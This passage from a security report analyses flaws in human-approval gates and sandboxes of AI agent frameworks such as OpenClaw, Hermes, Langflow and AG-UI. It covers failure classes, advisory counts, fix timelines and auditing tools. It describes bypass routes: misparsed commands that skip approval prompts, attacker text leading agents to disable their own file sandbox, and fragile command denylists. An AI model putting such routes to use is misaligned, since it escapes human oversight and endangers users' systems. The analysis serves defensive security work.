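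When a check misparses a command, the user often sees no approval prompt. The check classifies the command as harmless or already allowed, and the shell runs something else. Any product that filters commands by parsing them faces this risk. Adversa AI has surveyed such filters.

People can also gain the power to approve an agent's actions by changing the approval rules. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a general route through which OpenClaw's gateway sent commands to a node, including the command that sets the node's approval rules. Any client that could run commands through this route could therefore also decide which commands needed approval. The maintainers removed that command from the route and added a separate refusal. The 13 advisories about changeable names are similar, but in those the wrong person gained the ability to instruct the agent rather than to approve its actions.

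The missing-gate class is the broadest and includes settings that remove a protection. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that text from an attacker could lead agents in DeepSeek Harness to switch off their file sandbox without anyone's approval. Fixed releases start at 0.1.2-alpha.2. The sandbox may have worked correctly until the agent switched it off. A framework that requires approval for risky actions should also require it before the model can turn off the protection against them.

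A missing gate can also let in a tool call from the wrong source. Tool calls normally come from the model, but OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026) describes how Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, could run one submitted by a client program. This happened when a step that cleaned up incoming messages dropped the last message in a conversation. Versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 6.5.

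Hermes skips prompts in containers. This behavior belongs in the same class, even though the developers chose it, because the classes describe what happened to the approval. Whether the behavior counts as a vulnerability depends on what the developers promised users.

Some sandbox failures fall outside all eight classes. CrewAI's fallback sandbox let code call C functions, and Claude Code's macOS sandbox let code redirect a file edit. In both cases, the containment failed regardless of what anyone had approved. Semantic Kernel's search filter also doesn't fit neatly into any class. It is closest to a misread command, because the check accepted a filter that did more than the check's developers had anticipated.

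### A flaw that fits two classes

OpenClaw's flaw with bundled tools, GHSA-gwqp-86q6-w47g, is both a misread command and a case of overbroad reuse. OpenClaw did not detect that the bundle was starting a shell, and then saved the user's "always" approval for the whole bundle.

The fix dealt with both problems. Identifying the program inside the bundle corrects the misreading, and saving nothing when that fails prevents reuse.

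If each flaw can have only one class, overbroad reuse seems the better choice here. A user who answered "allow once" would have approved only the command on the screen, and the misreading would have done no harm. Someone else could reasonably choose the other class, since better parsing would also have prevented the flaw. PraisonAI's stored approvals also fit more than one class, because the prompt misled users about how long their answer would last. Any count of flaws by class therefore depends partly on the judgment of the person sorting them.

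### A request with no expiry time

AG-UI is a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use to work with them. Under its draft specification, an agent that needs an answer from outside must end its run with a list of what it is waiting for, and may not report the run as a success. A request can have an expiry time. AG-UI's documentation forbids clients from answering after that time, and a late answer produces an error.

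CVE-2026-120237 concerns requests with no expiry time. CodeReport Global's *AG-UI Client CVEs* (2026) explains that a missing expiry can stall a run in versions 0.0.1 to 0.0.58 of AG-UI's TypeScript client, a package with more than 700,000 downloads a week. The flaw became public on 1 November with four others and has a score of 4.3. Version 1.0.0 fixed two of the five, but this one still had no released fix on 4 November. Upgrading to 1.0.3 may not solve the problem, even though that version is outside the listed affected range.

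This is in one respect the mildest of the eight failures, because nothing runs without permission, but it can still do harm. Suppose an agent that orders food for a school kitchen asks the cook on Friday to approve next week's order. The cook is off sick, so the request stays open. On Monday the kitchen has no food, although nobody refused the order. When the cook returns two weeks later and clicks "approve", the agent places an order for a week that has already passed.

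An expiry time would prevent the late order, but the kitchen would still go without food on Monday unless the agent could ask somebody else. OpenClaw and Hermes both deny a command when the prompt times out, which is a sensible default for dangerous commands. CodeReport Global similarly recommends that applications using AG-UI set a deadline for every request and cancel or block any request without one.

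Developers could easily treat a stalled approval as an ordinary bug and fix it without publishing an advisory. The table's single entry for stalled approvals is therefore poor evidence that they are rare.

### Where OpenClaw's 470 advisories fall

The eight classes come from selected cases, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. Suwansathit and colleagues came closest to a systematic count by comparing their 470 OpenClaw advisories, collected up to mid-April, with an earlier set of 190 from February.

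| Part of OpenClaw | February set | April set | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 81 |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 | 84 |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 31 |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 29 |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 22 |
| All other parts | 12 | 45 | 33 |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 280 |

Command policy, tool dispatch and the container boundary are the parts closest to approval, tool gating and sandboxing. Together they account for 185 of the 470 advisories, or 39 percent, but the match is rough. In the February set, 30 of the 40 tool-dispatch advisories concerned files and processes. Seven of those 30 involved using up memory or other resources, and another seven involved network requests to addresses OpenClaw should have blocked. Neither problem has much to do with which functions the model may call.

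Some approval failures may also be counted in other categories. The chat command that let the wrong client approve commands was an approval failure, but a study organised by component would probably count it under the gateway. Failures involving approvals typed in Discord could be counted under messaging channels. The true share of advisories about approval, gating and sandboxing could therefore be higher or lower than 39 percent.

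The container advisories do describe clear failures in sandbox setup. In one, OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker without checking whether they exposed the host. The maintainers added a check that blocks sensitive host folders and Docker's control socket. Because the fix added 691 lines and removed only six, the researchers infer that OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults and enforced almost nothing itself.

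The researchers call the gateway the highest-risk part of OpenClaw, which is true based on the total number of advisories. But the share of advisories rated high or critical was similar for the gateway (54 of 121, or 45 percent) and the container boundary (16 of 39, or 41 percent).

Parts of the paper's close analysis still rest on the February set, although the researchers present it as covering all 470 advisories. They discuss 40 gateway advisories, 35 for messaging and seven for plugins and skills, while the April totals are 121, 119 and 28. Their explanation of why the messaging adapters failed therefore draws on fewer than a third of the messaging advisories. The later advisories may well have the same causes, but the paper does not establish this.

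The two sets also lead to different conclusions about OpenClaw. In February, the three parts of the program most closely related to approval, gating and sandboxing made up 54 percent of the advisories. They made up only 29 percent of the 280 advisories added by mid-April. Researchers may have moved on to parts that had received less attention, or the maintainers may have fixed the easier flaws in command policy first. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

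### Other ways to sort the flaws

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) divides OpenClaw's vulnerabilities into six categories, one of which is "Approval System Bypass". It attributes all four CVEs in that category to a mismatch between the action shown for approval and the action executed. This explanation fits one flaw in how OpenClaw displayed arguments and another in how it handled environment variables.

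That explanation fits the other two flaws less well, because an accurate prompt would not have fixed either. In the wrapper flaw, the prompt could be accurate, and the harm came later from the approval that OpenClaw saved. In the flaw involving text split across lines, the command could get past the allowlist without any prompt.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader taxonomy, based on the language model's part in the flaw. It defines an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one that cannot be exploited unless the model does something. The researchers collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five team members reviewed the records by hand. Only 41 vulnerabilities, or 1.4 percent, met the definition.

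| How the model's output caused harm | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The application ran code or an expression written by the model | 20 |
| The application ran a database query written by the model | 7 |
| The model chose a tool or its arguments | 7 |
| The application displayed the model's output unsafely | 4 |
| The application parsed or routed the model's output unsafely | 3 |

This taxonomy addresses a different question from the eight classes, because an approval can fail without the model contributing and a model can also cause harm where nobody had planned an approval. Semantic Kernel's search filter would go in the first row and its download helper in the third. Roo Code's flaw could also go in the third when a file in the project led the model to request the command. ZCode's flaw would probably not count, because the program connected to a project's servers before the model had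 done anything.

The researchers rated 51.2 percent of the 41 vulnerabilities as critical, a larger share than among ordinary vulnerabilities. Their list of components came from huntr, a site that pays rewards for flaws in AI software, so the sample probably favors projects where finding a flaw earns a large reward. They also tested 20 combinations of AI models and repair tools on these vulnerabilities. Sixteen of the 20 failed to repair anything in at least one category, and the tool-choice category was among the hardest. That category has only seven cases, so a few unusually difficult ones could account for the result.

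### The proposal for a CWE entry

For most of 2026, the CWE list had no entry written for approval gates in AI agents. The security researcher Eran Segal had requested one on 24 December 2025. *Bypass of Human Authorization Controls* (cmullaly-mitre, 2025), posted on GitHub from what appears to be a MITRE staff account, reproduces his request.

Segal wanted a new entry for techniques that let an attacker carry out a dangerous action without the required approval. In the request, Segal mentioned more than 20 vulnerabilities in products including Claude, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Copilot, Warp and Codex. None of this work was public yet, and Segal planned to present it at the RSA security conference in March 2026.

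Segal argued that these flaws arise because companies try hard to limit how often they ask a person for approval. A company may use a text pattern that is too loose, or show the person a message unrelated to the action. It may also let a second language model decide whether to ask at all. None of the cases classified here resulted from a mistaken decision by such a model, although Hermes uses one by default.

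MITRE responded on 28 October 2026 by widening an existing entry, *CWE-356*, and credited Segal's suggestion. It renamed the entry from *Product UI does not Warn User of Unsafe Actions* to "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action". The entry now covers products that should get a human's authorization for a security-critical action but do not properly consult the person or a stand-in, such as a policy set in advance. MITRE also added "Human-in-the-Loop" as an alternative term.

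The revision was part of CWE version 5.0, which, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), added 16 weaknesses. The credit to Segal in CWE-356 suggests that MITRE chose to expand that entry instead of creating the one Segal had proposed.

The new wording fits missing gates and late prompts well. One of MITRE's examples is a coding tool that ran a project's plugins before asking the user to approve them. The wording could also cover overbroad reuse and misread commands, because MITRE lists bugs that stop a product from detecting that it needs a human decision.

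Other classes of failure still belong under other labels. A misleading prompt fits better under CWE-451, MITRE's entry for interfaces that misrepresent critical information. Changed actions fit the existing label for time-of-check flaws, and wrong approvers fit the labels for missing or incorrect authorization. A stalled approval fits none of these. Researchers looking for approval failures will therefore have to search under several labels.

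The revision also makes comparisons over time harder. MITRE kept the number 356, so the entry's examples now include both AI coding tools and document editors that ran macros without prompting the user. If the number of flaws labelled CWE-356 rises in 2027, part of the increase may come from the broader definition. Older approval flaws will keep their present labels unless someone changes them.

### What the counts leave out

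The number of advisories depends partly on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. According to the dates Suwansathit and colleagues give, researchers filed about four OpenClaw advisories a day until 16 February, about 12 a day for the rest of the month, and about five a day from March to mid-April. A change in the quality of OpenClaw's code is unlikely to explain a threefold increase that lasted twelve days. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the first wave as a coordinated audit, and the second began while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first.

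The total also depends on who is counting. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed just over 100 OpenClaw advisories by April, while Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 by mid-April. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the rules each tracker uses to combine records. Someone comparing OpenClaw with another framework could reach opposite conclusions depending on which tracker each total came from.

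Disclosure policy affects which kinds of failure appear in advisories. A table built only from CVE records would miss the approval failures that Hermes's maintainers treat as ordinary bugs, as well as Claude Code's misleading prompts, because Anthropic rejected the report about them.

Incomplete fixes add more entries to some classes than to others. If OpenClaw had fixed all of its wrappers at once in February, the overbroad reuse class could have had far fewer entries, even though the original mistake would have been just as serious.

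Some flaws are also easier to prove. A researcher can demonstrate a misread command with a short test that gives the same result every time. To show that a prompt misleads people, the researcher may have to argue about what a reasonable person would notice, and the vendor can disagree.

Advisories can show that an approval gate was broken, but they provide almost no evidence about how well people use one that works. The largest gap concerns people who approve an accurate prompt without reading it. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of family photographs, shows the full command, and waits for approval. The user, who has already clicked "allow" thirty times that morning, clicks it again and loses the photographs. The framework worked as designed, so there is no flaw to report in an advisory.

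Neither the advisories nor the studies by Suwansathit, Li or Ma and their colleagues report acceptance rates, the share of prompts that users approve. Even a reliable rate might barely differ between a careful user and one who approves everything. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful. A user who refuses only those five has an acceptance rate of 99.5 percent, while one who approves all 1,000, including the harmful ones, has a rate of 100 percent.

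A more useful measure would be how often people refuse requests that researchers know to be harmful. Researchers could mix a few such requests into ordinary work and record which ones people catch. They could also vary how many harmless prompts come first, to test whether approval fatigue makes people miss more of the harmful requests.

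## How long fixes took

The public dates only partly show how long each flaw left users exposed. For most agent frameworks, the dates show how long the developers waited to announce a fix, but not how long they took to make it.

### Five intervals

The time between a mistake in the code and a safe installation has five parts.

| Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Introduction to report | How long the flaw existed before anyone told the developers |
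| Report to fix | How long the developers took to correct the code |
| Fix to release | How long users waited for a version containing the correction |
| Release to advisory | How long users could install the correction without knowing why they should |
| Advisory to installation | How long users took to act once they could have known |

The last three can happen in a different order, because developers sometimes publish an advisory before they release the corrected version.

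Time to fix normally means the time from the report of a flaw to the release of a fix, but some researchers measure from an earlier point. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) measures from the code change that introduced the flaw. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems Dependency* (2021) measures from the first affected release. On that measure, half of the disclosed vulnerabilities in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, took 55 months to fix. Developers presumably did not know about the flaws for most of that time, so the figure is not comparable to a vendor's promise to fix flaws within 90 days of a report.

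Semantic Kernel's download helper shows why the starting point for timing a fix matters. Its developers exposed the function to the model in April 2025 and corrected this in February 2026, so the flaw lasted about ten months. The public records don't show when Microsoft learned of it.

### Why unfixed reports have to be counted

Leaving out reports that are still open can make a project look much faster at fixing flaws than it is. Suppose a project receives ten reports on the same day. Six months later, its developers have fixed six of the flaws, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 days, and the other four are still open. The median for the six fixed flaws is 35 days, but the developers took 60 days to fix half of the ten.

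The median covers only fixed flaws, so it can improve when the developers fix fewer of them. If they had given up on the flaw that took 90 days, the median would have dropped to 30 days.

Statisticians call an open report right-censored because they know only that its time to fix is longer than the time observed so far. They usually include such reports by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates the share of reports still open after each number of days. For each day on which a fix occurred, counted from the date of the report, the estimator multiplies the previous share by the fraction of remaining reports that were not fixed that day.

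In the example, 60 percent of the reports are still open after day 40. Suppose one of these arrived only 50 days before the count. Nobody can know whether it will still be open on day 60, so it leaves the calculation on day 50, and five reports remain. When the developers fix one of the five on day 60, the estimate falls to 60 × 4/5, or 48 percent. The median is the time at which the estimate first reaches 50 percent or less, which here is still 60 days. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) adds that a few extreme cases distort this median less than they would an average.

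Leaving out unfixed vulnerabilities can make a large difference. In the 2021 study of npm, 128 of the 693 vulnerabilities (18 percent) had no fix, and excluding them would have removed many of the slowest cases.

The estimator treats every open report as one the developers may still fix, which is not always true. Roo Code's developers have closed the project, and Anthropic rejected Wiz's report about misleading prompts. Anyone measuring time to fix has to decide whether to count such cases as open forever or exclude them, and the choice can greatly affect the result.

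### What the public dates measure

The table lists eight flaws from 2026 and the dates given in their public records. The dates for Mistral Vibe, the Claude Agent SDK and ZCode come from Cornelißen, and those for OpenClaw come from GitLab.

| Flaw | Reported to the developers | Corrected version released | Made public | What the dates measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe, misread command | Not given | 12 September | 13 to 16 October | Release to advisory, 31 to 34 days |
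| Claude Agent SDK, session ID | Not given | 17 July | 16 October | Release to advisory, 91 days |
| OpenClaw, shortened display | Not given | 18 May, if the version number is the date | 2 July | Release to advisory, 45 days |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Not given | 13 April | 17 March | Advisory to release, 27 days |
| Hermes Agent, CVE-2026-10222 | "Early", no date | By 28 July | 1 June | Release at most 57 days after publication |
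| CrewAI, CVE-2026-37007 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Nothing |
| ZCode, MCP settings | Not given | None confirmed by 26 October | 13 to 16 October | No confirmed fix for at least 10 days |
| AG-UI, missing expiry | Not given | None by 4 November | 1 November | No fix for at least 3 days |

None of the eight rows gives a time to fix, because none has a starting date. Mistral's 31 to 34 days would be the same whether it corrected its parser within hours of a report or several months later. Cursor corrected a misleading prompt within three days, a rare case of a published repair time.

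The start and end dates of OpenClaw's 45 days are both uncertain. The version number looks like a date, but the developers could have released that version later. GitLab's date may also be later than the maintainers' own announcement. If the version numbers are release dates, OpenClaw's first wrapper flaw became public after eight days and its file-locking flaw after 21.

The time from fix to release is also hard to measure for OpenClaw, because Zhang and colleagues could not recover the corrected code for 130 of 602 advisories.

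### Records without a clear end

CVE-2026-10222 is an injection flaw in the code Hermes uses to clean up environment settings. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-10222* (2026), someone told the vendor about it "early" but never got a response. The same entry, updated on 28 July, lists a code change and a corrected version, 0.18.0, so the flaw was evidently fixed.

Researchers who relied on the description would wrongly count this flaw as unfixed. The version list correctly shows it as fixed, but they still couldn't calculate the time to fix because "early" doesn't give an exact date.

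CrewAI's CVE-2026-37007 let a file-writing tool save files outside its permitted folder. The official record lists the code change that fixed it but no corrected version. Other databases treated every release after 1.10.2rc1, a test version, as fixed. Garware tested the next stable releases and found the flaw in 1.11.0 but not in 1.11.1. Anyone relying on those databases would wrongly think 1.11.0 was safe, and a researcher using them would underestimate how long the fix took. Garware did not test every version in between, so 1.11.1 may not be the first with the fix.

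Errors like this are fairly common. *X.js* (2026) is a collection of vulnerabilities in npm packages, each with a working test. For 947 of them, the advisory listed a corrected version, but the test attack still succeeded on that version in 94 cases (10 percent). Some of these advisories may name the wrong release, but two packages were still vulnerable in their latest version, which every advisory listed as safe. One of the two had more than 980,000 downloads a week.

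Even when a fix date is correct, the package may still contain similar flaws. The researchers looked for advisories about a type of weakness that the developers had already fixed once in the same package. The median gap between one such advisory and the next was 11 days in AI agents and tools, compared with 2.8 years in other libraries. The short gaps could come from incomplete fixes or from many people examining the same code at once. Either way, a project can fix every reported flaw within a week and still have a vulnerable version in circulation for months.

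### How fast other developers fix reports

Lbath and colleagues provide the best recent baseline, drawn from 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative. This programme, run by the security company Trend Micro, passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives the vendors 120 days to release a fix. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 flaws.

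Google's Chrome team was faster, fixing outside reports in a median of 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days.

These medians cover only fixed flaws. Lbath and colleagues also collected the share of reports that developers fixed at all, and it varied enormously.

| Source of the reports | How they reached the developers | Reported | Fixed |
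|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, automated testing of the Linux kernel | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
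| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Across all the programmes studied, outside maintainers fixed 5 to 26 percent of the reports they received in bulk. The median time to fix for syzbot must therefore be longer than 90 days, however quickly developers repaired the flaws they did fix.

The two findings are compatible because maintainers who receive ten times as many reports can still fix a few at the usual speed and leave the rest. The median time for fixed flaws would not change, while far more flaws would stay open. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the time to fix "has not shifted noticeably", which is accurate for the reports that vendors fixed but could reassure readers too much about the others.

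The programmes are hard to compare. Lbath and colleagues point out that they differ in their targets and in the severity, age and validity of their reports. Some shares count only fixes made within 90 days, while others count every fix up to a certain date. A report sent in October had little chance of a fix by November, so a programme that has recently sent many reports will have a low share even if the maintainers work quickly. The way someone sends a report may matter a great deal, but we can't tell from these figures.

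These figures are even harder to compare with those for the agent frameworks. Mistral's 31 days is how long it waited to announce a finished repair, so it isn't directly comparable with the Zero Day Initiative's 96. Developers usually publish an advisory once they have a fix, so a count of advisories mostly leaves out reports that nobody answered. The bulk programmes include those reports, which makes their 5 to 26 percent hard to compare with PraisonAI, whose maintainers listed a fixed version in all 120 of the project's advisories from the first half of the year.

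### Langflow: attacks before there was a fix

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents and workflows. Its users can share a workflow that anyone can run without logging in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017*, a visitor could replace the stored workflow with a different one, and Langflow then ran any code in the replacement without a sandbox. This is a missing gate in the classification used earlier.

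The flaw became public on 17 March 2026. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it within 20 hours, on decoy systems it runs to observe attackers. An attacker first stole sensitive data just under 25 hours after the flaw became public.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it. CISA lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, so the listing confirms that attackers used this one. The 20-hour figure comes from Sysdig alone.

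Users' safety normally depends on when they install a fix, but in March Langflow users had no fixed release to install. In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) tested version 1.8.2 and found it still vulnerable, although Langflow's release notes, NVD and GitHub's database all presented it as fixed. The maintainers' advisory correctly gave 1.9.0 as the first fixed version, but they had not released it. The day before the test results came out, users had asked for a ready-made container image of 1.8.2 so that they could upgrade, and the one they got did not protect them.

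Engelberg and Ouzan, of the software company JFrog, recommended switching to a nightly build (an automatically produced test version), which did block the attack. The fix therefore existed by 26 March at the latest. Langflow (2026) announced the stable version 1.9 on 13 April, 27 days after the advisory and five days after CISA's deadline. At least 18 of those 27 days passed between fix and release, and would not be counted in a study that measured only the time from report to fix.

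That repair did not fully secure the sharing feature. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), published on 23 June, describes another flaw in it that let a visitor supply code for a workflow to run. Version 1.9.2 fixed that flaw.

Langflow's timeline is not unusual for a flaw that attackers use. CISA listed the flaw five days after its record reached NVD. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE records, the median delay in each year since 2022 was between two and five days.

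Most approval flaws are unlikely to be exploited as quickly as Langflow's. Anyone on the internet could attack an exposed Langflow server without an account. To exploit OpenClaw's shortened display, an attacker had to be able to submit a command already and then wait for a person to approve it, so attackers scanning the internet for easy targets are less likely to try.

### Getting the fix installed

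Many users take a long time to install a fix after it becomes available. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of a company's machines. They also cite Verizon's report that organisations fully dealt with only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

Fixes for agent sandboxes involve another step, because a sandbox product usually contains an isolation engine that somebody else develops. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, examined five such products in May. The engines' developers generally had fixes ready on the day they disclosed a flaw, but the products took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt new engine versions. Arrakis had last updated its engine in February 2025. E2b had gone 399 days without changing the default engine for people who run it on their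 own servers, and outsiders can't see which version its cloud service uses.

An old engine does no harm if no relevant fix has come out since. But some of these sandbox products lack fixes that have been released for their engines, and users who keep the product up to date would reasonably assume they have those fixes.

### Whether to publish after the release

Langflow's users would have been safer if the developers had released version 1.9 before publishing details of the vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* quotes Sysdig as saying that attackers "built working exploits directly from the advisory description". Until that release, users could do little except stop using Langflow or install a test build.

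Mistral and Anthropic released their fixes before their advisories, so anyone who updated promptly had them by the time the details were public. But users who postpone updates, as many companies do to avoid breaking their own software, had no reason to hurry. A developer whose web application accepted session IDs from visitors could have left a critical flaw in place for 91 days with no advisory about it.

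The usual defence of a long delay, that it keeps the flaw from attackers, is weak for open-source software because the corrected code is already public. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write attacks on browser engines within hours. Anil Madhavapeddy, as summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), similarly argues that AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks and that projects need to release fixes faster. If this is right, releasing a fix without announcing it hides the flaw mainly from the people who need to install the fix.

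Long delays are also no longer normal. For the npm packages covered by *X.js*, the median gap between a patch's release and its advisory was 64 days in 2021 but has been between one and five days since 2023. In 2026, developers released 90 percent of the patches within the 30 days before the advisory. The three agent products in the table with a known gap all took longer than that, but they are too few to show that agent developers are slower in general, and not all of them are npm packages.

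Users who rely on Dependabot's alerts wait even longer, because Segal and colleagues found that recent advisories waited about three weeks on average for GitHub's review. A one-month delay by the developers can therefore become almost two months for these users. The wait for review was 22 days when the fix showed signs of an AI coding agent and 19 days for other advisories from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance.

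A delay of a few days seems reasonable, since it gives automatic updates time to reach people. A delay of one to three months is much harder to justify unless other affected vendors need to finish their own fixes. Developers who need the time can still say in the release notes that the version fixes a serious security flaw, without giving details. Such a note may prompt some attackers to study the new code, but it also gives users a reason to update that day. Many developers don't include one. In *Open or Sneaky?* (2021), a study of 4,377 advisories across seven package collections, only 61.5 percent of security releases had notes that documented the fix.

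## What the advisories imply for developers, deployers and regulators

Developers can find a working fix in these advisories for most kinds of approval failure, but much less evidence of how far each fix reduces harm. A released fix shows that one project could build and ship the change, while a study can measure how often a weakness occurs or a defence fails. Some sensible changes are supported only by advice.

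| Change | Failure behind it | Best support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and store the exact action | OpenClaw's trimmed spaces and shortened commands | Demonstrated by fixes | Long prompts, and some scripts won't run |
| Limit saved approvals | OpenClaw's wrappers, PraisonAI's stored approvals | Exact matching demonstrated by a release; expiry only advised | More prompts |
| Block when a check is uncertain | CrewAI's fallback, OpenClaw's unknown options | Demonstrated by fixes; a study measured how often denylists fail | Legitimate work stops |
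| Apply one policy on every backend | Hermes's containers, CrewAI's fallback | Only advised | Needless prompts in disposable containers |
| Test sibling paths after a fix | PraisonAI's templates | Measured in one case | Developer time |
| Publish complete dates and versions | Hermes's undated report, CrewAI's missing version | Studies measured the gaps; the benefit is only advised | Extra work, and slow repairs become visible |

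### What developers should change

Showing people the exact action would have prevented several of OpenClaw's flaws, but they may approve a command two screens long without reading to the end. A framework could reject commands above a set length and have the model split them up. That would break some legitimate tasks, and the advisories contain no evidence that people read shorter approval prompts more carefully.

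OpenClaw now ties a saved approval to the exact arguments and folder. For an agent that runs forty tests by name, this could mean forty prompts instead of one. Expiry times for approvals have weaker support. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research design that gives an agent time-limited permissions and withdraws them when a subtask ends. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision if software checks permissions only at startup. Neither source establishes how long an approval should last. The end of the task seems a reasonable limit, since the user was probably not thinking further ahead.

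The best measured evidence concerns lists of forbidden commands. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub projects and tested these bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. This is a strong reason to block whatever a check does not recognise, although the study did not measure how well that alternative works.

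A second result in Rashidi's survey seems to partly fill that gap. Open Agent Passport, which applies a fixed policy before each tool call, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6 percent to zero under a strict policy. Its developers assumed that nobody had compromised the software enforcing the policy. Many of the advisories concern flaws in that kind of software, so zero is too optimistic for a real framework. Blocking can also disrupt legitimate work, as when a scheduled job fails overnight because the policy blocked a container service from restarting.

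The case for using one approval policy on every backend is inferred from CrewAI and Hermes, since neither project adopted such a policy. It would give people who use disposable containers approval prompts that protect nothing, unless they could turn off the prompts for those containers.

After a fix, developers should also test every other route to the same operation. For example, Garware's test of PraisonAI found one route fixed and another still open in the same version. Each route needs one test of an action the framework should block and another of an action it should allow. Developers first have to find the routes, which is hard to do by reading through a project like OpenClaw, which has more than 16,000 code files.

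### Searching for missing checks automatically

Zhang and colleagues built ClawAudit to search an agent's source code for weaknesses without running it. It adds rules for agent software to two existing tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep looks for patterns in the structure of code, while CodeQL queries a database built from the code and can follow some calls between functions. Many of ClawAudit's rules look for a function that performs a sensitive operation without calling the matching check, as unprotected sibling paths often do.

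The researchers collected all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and another 26 because the affected files contained nothing the tools could scan. That left 446. They wrote the rules using the 229 advisories published before 1 April and tested the rules once on the 217 published later.

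| Tool | Flaws detected with standard rules | Flaws detected with ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

These percentages are recall, the share of known flaws that a tool detects. Recall on the later advisories was within four percentage points of recall on the earlier ones, so the rules also work beyond the examples used to write them.

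The test was generous, however, because it counted a flaw as detected if the tool raised any warning in any file that the fix had changed, even if the warning concerned something else. A tool that flagged every file would score 100 percent. On OpenClaw's full code, ClawAudit raised about one warning for every five files, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the results. But files that need security fixes are likely to contain a lot of risky-looking code, which would raise the score.

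The researchers also scanned the full code of a version from 5 June and got 3,473 warnings from Semgrep and 3,756 from CodeQL. They checked 25 from each tool, and only three (12 percent) in each group were correct. At ten minutes per warning, one person would need more than 14 working weeks to check all the Semgrep warnings. Even a correct warning meant only that the code matched the pattern, not that anyone could exploit it.

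All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, such as one that flags a sandbox that is off by default and one that flags an authorisation function that allows requests by default. Developers could run rules like these on every code change and save broad rules for an occasional audit.

ClawAudit is much weaker at finding incomplete lists. Using its rules across all 446 advisories, CodeQL and Semgrep each detected nine of the ten time-of-check flaws, but CodeQL detected only eight of the 16 incomplete denylists and Semgrep only six. A scanner can't detect a missing entry unless its rules specify what the list should contain. The wrappers that OpenClaw failed to recognise were omissions of this kind, so even a framework whose code is scanned needs to refuse to save approvals it can't interpret.

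An auditing tool can avoid many false alarms by running the agent. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maps how an agent's parts connect, picks out routes from outside input to sensitive operations, and tries each one with the agent's protections in place. In tests on five open-source agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo Code), it triggered 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVE numbers. About 63 percent of the routes it tried led to a confirmed vulnerability, and an audit took about 40 minutes per agent.

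That 63 percent can't be compared with ClawAudit's 12 percent, because the first is a share of routes the system had already selected and the second is a share of individual warnings in a different program. On Langflow, where the tools could be compared directly, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, while one earlier tool found three and another found none. These numbers don't show how many flaws all three tools missed. Developers could reasonably use both approaches, scanning the code to find places worth testing and then running the agent to see which matter.

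Zhang and colleagues could not recover the code changes for 130 of the 602 advisories they collected. Rules based on the flaws in those advisories might have found similar ones. An advisory should link to the code change, list every affected version, and give the dates of the report, the fix and the release. This takes a few minutes if somebody kept the dates, but maintainers may not want to publish a long delay.

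### What a company should show before relying on approval

A company may cite human approval in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use). The sentence "a person approves every risky action" combines several claims, and each can be false even if the others are true.

| Claim | Evidence the company should have | Failure it could reveal |
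|---|---|---|
| Approval is on | The version, settings and backend in actual use | OpenClaw's defaults, Hermes's containers |
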